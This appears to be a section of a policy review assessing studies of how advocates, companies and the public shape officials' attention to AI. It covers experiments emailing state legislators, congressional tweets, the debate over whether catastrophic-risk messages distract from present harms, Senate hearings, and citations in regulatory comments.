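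AI news is also so frequent that almost any official act will follow some of it. Suppose notable AI events happen at random, once a fortnight on average. The chance that at least one happened in the 30 days before an official act is 1 − e^(−30/14), or about 88 per cent, even if officials ignore the news. For the week before, the chance is still about 39 per cent. The same calculation applies to open letters, which have also become common.

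A better test would start before the next incident. Researchers could list the proposals that advocates, companies and officials have ready now, recording each one's date and the problem it is meant to solve. After the incident, they could check which of these proposals officials took up and ask those officials where they first saw them. If officials mostly chose ideas that were not on the list, having a proposal ready would matter less than Kingdon thought.

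## Experiments and text studies: what shapes attention and what gets crowded out

Researchers can't observe how 2023 would have gone without ChatGPT or without the advocates, but they can send officials different messages at random and compare how the officials respond. Since only chance decides who gets which message, a large difference in behaviour is probably an effect of the message. Most evidence about influence on AI policy lacks such a good comparison. So far, though, researchers studying AI policy have used this method only to measure small acts, such as clicking on a link.

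### Emails to 7,300 state legislators

In late 2021, two political scientists at Purdue University worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators, nearly all of them. Schiff and Schiff describe the emails in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Some legislators got a story, such as one about growing US-Chinese competition or one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others got neutral facts with a fact sheet. A control group got only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website. Each email also emphasised either economic and geopolitical competition or social and ethical effects, making six versions. All of them included an invitation to a webinar that December.

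In their journal article *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether anyone in an office clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories raised it by 34 per cent, but they treat the two as equally effective. Ethical messages did as well as economic ones in both parties.

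How much this 34 per cent increase matters depends on how many offices respond to the basic email. If 30 in every 1,000 do, a story raises the number to about 40. If 200 do, it raises the number to 268.

Legislatures with more staff and money engaged more, and so did states that had not yet legislated on AI. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislators with the least access to information are also harder to reach.

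The experiment is good evidence that an outside organisation can get some of an official's attention with a single email. It is much weaker evidence about AI safety advocates, because neither frame was about catastrophic risk. The results may also differ today, because an unsolicited email about AI was probably more novel in 2021 and legislators were less divided over the subject. *How new issues become polarized*, which draws on a survey of 129 state legislators, describes early AI policymaking in the United States as apparently bipartisan and examines how partisanship has taken root since.

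A click also doesn't put an issue on the agenda. Adam Zelizer ran a more demanding experiment in an unnamed southern state, described in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. Zelizer chose 16 real bills and gave each of about 75 legislators briefings on four of them, selected at random. Legislators were more likely to cosponsor a bill if they had heard the briefing on it. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) also studied how legislators take cues from colleagues, which can spread a briefing's effect to those who never heard it. All 16 bills were already before the legislature, so the experiment shows that briefings can win support for a proposal, but not that they can get a new one considered. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on AI.

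### Does Congress follow the public?

Advocates who campaign in public hope that officials will notice what people are talking about. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for signs that they do in about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used keyword lists to identify tweets about innovation, ethics or international competition, then tested whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did.

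The table gives the estimated change in Congress's tweets when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much that tweeting usually varied from week to week. The p-value is the chance of finding a relationship at least this strong if there were none.

| Subject | Congress's usual tweets per week | Extra tweets | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% | 0.003 |
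| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% | 0.733 |

In the other direction, a similar rise in Congress's tweets was associated with only 2 per cent more tweets from the public. A second model, which included New York Times coverage and estimated effects over the following weeks, showed much the same pattern. Schiff concluded that the public led Congress's attention to AI, but only for AI in general and its economic side.

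The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The estimate for ethics is smaller and less certain than the one for innovation, but chance could easily have produced the difference. The gap is 0.2 tweets a week, with a standard error of about 0.26 by a rough calculation from the p-values. With about two tweets a week on each subject, there are too few data to show that Congress listened to the public on innovation but ignored it on ethics.

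Over the period, ethics rose from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, while its share of the public's AI tweets rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8. Something other than the public's tweets must explain most of the growth in Congress, and experts and campaign groups are the obvious candidates. An earlier dissertation, *Setting the Agenda for AI* (Schiff, 2022), concluded that the American AI agenda remained mainly expert-driven.

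People who tweet with #AI are an unrepresentative sample of the public, and Schiff acknowledges that they probably care more about innovation than others do. A product launch or a scandal could also have prompted both groups to tweet in the same week, and the models do not include such events. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) reports that state politicians respond both to people in their state, especially politically active partisans, and to national politicians.

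### The charge that catastrophe crowds out other harms

A message that wins an official's attention may take that attention from something else. Many critics say this happened in 2023, when warnings about extinction reached presidents and prime ministers. *Big bang, low bar*, which takes the warnings seriously, quotes a Nature editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for action on actual risks. It also quotes critics in the Washington Post who said the people giving the warnings obsess over one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others". Politico reported a similar complaint about AI advisers in Congress.

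The critics have a reasonable argument. Officials have limited time, and extinction is a more gripping subject than an unfair hiring program. People who lose a job or a benefit because of software rarely have a think tank to brief ministers for them. A rule about models that do not exist yet may also place no requirements on products that are doing harm now, which could suit AI companies very well. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that the fear of extinction reflects the worries of wealthy people in rich countries, while misinformation was already doing damage in places such as Kenya before the current chatbots arrived.

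The same article reports that a House of Lords committee also made this charge, calling apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, including cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The committee itself was therefore still attending to those harms, though it evidently thought that others might not be.

A recent version of the complaint concerns what chatbots do to their users. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that AI developers and researchers have overlooked addiction to AI systems and deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they rely on AI. They searched for keywords in the technical documents that seven leading American and Chinese developers published from 2022 to 2025, and in the titles and abstracts of papers at top AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, they found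 10 on threats to cognition and mental health. They found two on addiction and none on deskilling.

This is good evidence of neglect, at least among technical researchers, though a keyword search will miss some papers. It does not show that attention to catastrophic risk caused the neglect. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five other causes: legal compliance, commercial incentives, the difficulty of detecting the harm, researchers' preference for tractable problems, and industry's hold over academic research. They also found that developers had treated discrimination and hate speech as a main concern from the start, and that this was one of the two most common safety topics at the conferences, well ahead of malicious uses such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They did not include loss of control among the areas they counted, so their figures cannot show whether work on it grew at the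 expense of other work. They also did not examine what governments were considering.

In government, too, some of the neglect predates the alarm about extinction. Schiff, in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, examined early American AI policy and found that officials often mentioned ethics but seldom turned it into specific proposals. Economic and geopolitical concerns got more attention. Schiff's possible explanations include a lack of workable solutions, solutions that clashed with officials' values, and the limited powers of individual agencies. These would have held back rules on discrimination or surveillance even without any talk of extinction.

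### What 10,800 people worried about

The best-known test of the distraction charge is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the participants were in the United States and Britain. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

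Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about present harms. Whatever they had read, participants were much more concerned about problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about human extinction.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, which defends the safety movement, cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The claim is false in the form Hoes and Gilardi tested, which is that hearing about extinction makes people care less about bias. But they tested it with a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect.

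The larger difficulty is that a survey participant can become more afraid of extinction without becoming less afraid of losing a job, but a committee that spends a morning on one subject cannot spend it on another. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings a year on AI, all about present harms, and advocates persuade it to hold three about catastrophic risk. If the total stays at ten, present harms get three fewer hearings. If the alarm leads the committee to hold 14, present harms get one more, and subjects other than AI get four fewer. Its members could be just as worried about discrimination in both cases.

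The dispute therefore depends largely on whether catastrophic risk takes a share of a fixed amount of attention to AI or increases the total. This is hard to judge, as the British summit of 2023 shows. Its focus on extreme risks took a great deal of attention from discrimination and jobs if Rishi Sunak would otherwise have held a broader summit, but none if he would otherwise not have held one on AI at all.

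More recent events fit the charge poorly, because enthusiasm for preventing extinction hardly explains them. Britain's institute dropped bias from its remit when official interest in AI safety was also falling, and the Trump administration had its own reasons for objecting to work on misinformation and diversity.

One expert told Wei and colleagues that AI-generated text and images had distracted people from surveillance. Showing that catastrophic risk drew attention away from surveillance would require ruling out this possible explanation, as well as ordinary lack of interest.

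### Three beliefs in six Senate hearings

The third face of power operates before people have formed a demand, whereas a campaigner against surveillance who cannot get a hearing already knows what to ask for. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* argues that a new "common sense" has made AI's present course seem inevitable and essential to American prosperity.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for such beliefs in 15 hours of testimony by 21 witnesses at six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Guided by Lukes's account of power, Leach grouped statements into themes and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators shared: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building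 technology that upholds American values.

The clearest example concerns AI's promised benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the company's tools might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Leach argues that promises like these made present harms seem worth tolerating. This is also a kind of crowding out, in which promised benefits displace concern about present harms.

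Leach's other examples are less convincing, because the senators often spoke first. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA, said at the third hearing that the AI genie was already out of the bottle. Leach notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor, but Booker had used it at the first hearing, where Dally did not appear. Senator Chris Coons worried about Chinese values in AI at the first hearing, and one of the witnesses Leach quotes on the subject did not testify until the fifth. The senators may have heard these ideas from companies elsewhere. But the ideas are also common in Washington, and companies have reason to repeat what senators already believe.

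The method makes this difficult to tell, because one person chose and coded the passages, looking for beliefs of this kind, and did not count those that pointed the other way. Leach describes the witnesses as overwhelmingly from industry, but in the paper's own list, eight of the 21 have only a current industry label. Another five had mixed or former ties, including William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and came to criticise it.

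The hearings also left room for some strict proposals. Altman suggested a new agency to license the most capable models, and shortly before the third hearing Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley published a plan that included licensing. Leach's case is stronger for measures that would slow development or limit the power of the largest companies. Two witnesses, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". Because Blumenthal knew that people wanted a pause and dismissed it publicly, his remark is weak evidence that anybody prevented the demand from arising.

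### Safety as an argument against rules

Critics of AI companies sometimes argue more specifically that safety work itself can persuade officials that they do not need to regulate. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) develop this claim from a 2003 argument by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who showed how programmers could use code to reduce the burden a law places on them. Wu's main example was file-sharing software built to get around copyright law. Yew and Judge both list an affiliation with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which does AI safety research, so they are not hostile outsiders.

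Yew and Judge describe two ways in which a protective technology can also serve a company's legal interests. First, it can take an activity outside an existing law. For example, a company may encrypt personal data, or replace it with synthetic data, partly so that privacy rules no longer apply. Second, it can affect which laws officials write in future. Yew and Judge put open models, safety evaluations and alignment techniques in the second category.

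Their best example is evaluations, the tests that developers run to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous when they promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. But when legislators propose binding rules, companies say the same science is too immature. In a 2024 letter about California's SB 1047, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that this immaturity was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes voluntary testing look more credible, while binding rules remain delayed.

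Both statements can be true, since a test may be good enough to prompt extra caution but too unreliable to decide whether a company has broken the law. Yew and Judge do not deny this. They say their argument is that officials who consider only the techniques' protective purpose may miss the other purpose, not that the techniques fail to protect people.

Their paper catalogues mechanisms but does not measure how often any of them changed a law. In one case they cite, Google asked the EU in 2021 to exclude open-source software from the AI Act, and the final law contains a partial exemption. But many other people wanted one, so Google may have been lucky in Barry's sense. They also report that documents from the European Parliament's archive unit repeated the idea that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, "ensures" that the model follows them.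 The archive uses Anthropic's model and does not write AI policy, so this shows that a public body accepted a supplier's description, but not that any rule became weaker.

Voluntary practices can also prepare the way for a law, as the Seoul frameworks did in California. Three states passed binding rules even as company frameworks spread, which suggests that voluntary testing does not generally prevent regulation. The companies' argument may still have delayed or softened those laws, as Yew and Judge would expect.

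### Who brings evidence to regulators?

Companies know more about their own systems than anyone else, so they might control what officials learn by supplying most of the technical information. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in the public comments on 40 AI-related proposed rules and requests for information from 10 federal agencies.

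Tran and colleagues used a language model to find citations in 2,664 comments, then classified each source. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Self-citation was common in every group, though a small number of organisations accounted for more than half of it. They found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry overwhelm regulators with information.

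The extraction was fairly accurate. On a test set, about 82 per cent of the citing sentences the model returned were correct, and it found about 90 per cent of those it should have. The choice of comments is a bigger limitation. Tran and colleagues began with 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 very short ones, reasoning that these seldom contain much substance. Individuals had sent about 80 per cent of the removed comments, so the results describe organisations much better than they describe members of the public.

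Citation counts also miss some of the most useful information a company has, such as how its own model behaved in a test. A developer can report this to an agency without citing anything, and the agency may have no other source for it. More citations don't make a commenter more impartial either, since an advocacy group can choose its sources as selectively as a company can.

Tran and colleagues measured only the supply of evidence, not whether it changed a rule. They cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that in about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no related change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments to reject them and have a record to defend in court, so an advocate who counts citations in a final rule as successes may be including some rejections.

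### Learning or manipulation

An official whose views change after talking to a company or an advocate may have learned something. Leach, and also Yew and Judge, give reasons to suspect more, but the same conversation can look like education to one observer and manipulation to another. Manipulation in Bachrach and Baratz's sense goes unnoticed by the person it affects, so any change of mind raises some practical questions.

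One question is whether the official knew who was behind the message. If half the offices learn that a company paid for a briefing, and the briefing influences only the other half, its influence depended on hiding who paid. Another question is whether the belief responds to correction. Suppose a legislator hears the story of Robert Williams and concludes that facial recognition usually identifies the wrong person. The story is true, but one case cannot support a conclusion about error rates. The story worked as an introduction to the subject if the legislator changes that view on seeing reliable figures, while still worrying about wrongful arrests, but not if the figures make no difference.

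Advocates should face the same questions. A minister who hears that many scientists fear extinction has learned what those scientists think, but may not have learned how likely extinction is. That depends on what else was in the briefing, including the views of scientists who disagree. A senator who repeats Altman's hopes about cancer but forgets his warning has been misled partly by memory, since Altman gave the warning in public.

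None of the studies tests for this. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether legislators' offices engaged with the emails, not what anyone believed after reading them. Leach recorded what senators said, and senators have many reasons to sound optimistic about American companies whether or not they feel optimistic.

### Why the results differ

Schiff and Schiff found state legislators as interested in ethics as in economics, whereas Schiff's study of Congress found no clear response to the public's tweets about ethics. Both results may be right, because a think tank's emailed invitation calls for a reply from the legislator who receives it, while a hashtag isn't addressed to anyone in particular. The studies also covered different politicians in different years, and the estimate for Congress was imprecise.

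Leach seems to disagree more directly with Tran and colleagues. Leach saw industry shaping the discussion, while Tran and colleagues saw businesses supplying less evidence than others. But senators choose their witnesses, while anyone can send a comment, so companies may do better where someone has to invite them. They may also need fewer citations if officials already accept their premises. Schiff and Schiff found that legislators engaged with stories as readily as with expert information, which is another reason not to rely on citations alone.

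Present harms still get attention in all of these studies. The public worries about them most, state legislators' offices responded to emails about them, and members of Congress tweeted about them more each year until at least 2019. If little legislation addresses those harms, a lack of concern is probably not the main reason. Officials may lack time, workable proposals or the will to oppose companies. Of these, only the lack of time could easily be blamed on people warning about catastrophe.

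### What a better experiment would measure

A stronger design would copy Zelizer's and follow officials for long enough to see what they stop doing as well as what they start.

| Claim | What researchers would vary | What they would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Advocates put catastrophic risk on the agenda | Which offices get a briefing on it | Questions asked, hearings requested and bills introduced over the next year |
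| Catastrophic risk displaces other harms | The same briefing | Work on discrimination, jobs, surveillance and addiction, and on subjects other than AI |
| Companies narrow what officials think possible | Whether offices hear from companies, their critics or both | Which options officials call feasible before and after, and whether a correction changes their answers |

Testing the second claim would take a large sample. Suppose 20 per cent of offices would normally work on a bill about AI discrimination in a given year, and a briefing on catastrophe cuts this to 15 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 900 offices in each group. Congress has only 535 voting members, so they would have to use state legislatures, and the results might not apply to Congress.

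Larger effects on more common acts would be easier to detect. If a briefing raised the share of legislators who mention catastrophic AI risk in a debate from 30 to 45 per cent, an experiment could detect this with about 160 legislators in each group, and the House of Commons has 650 members. An advocacy group that plans to brief them all could randomly choose which members to brief in the first six months and which to brief later. Members talk to one another, so some of the effect would spread to those still waiting, and the experiment would probably understate it. The advocacy group would also have to publish the results even if the briefings had no effect.
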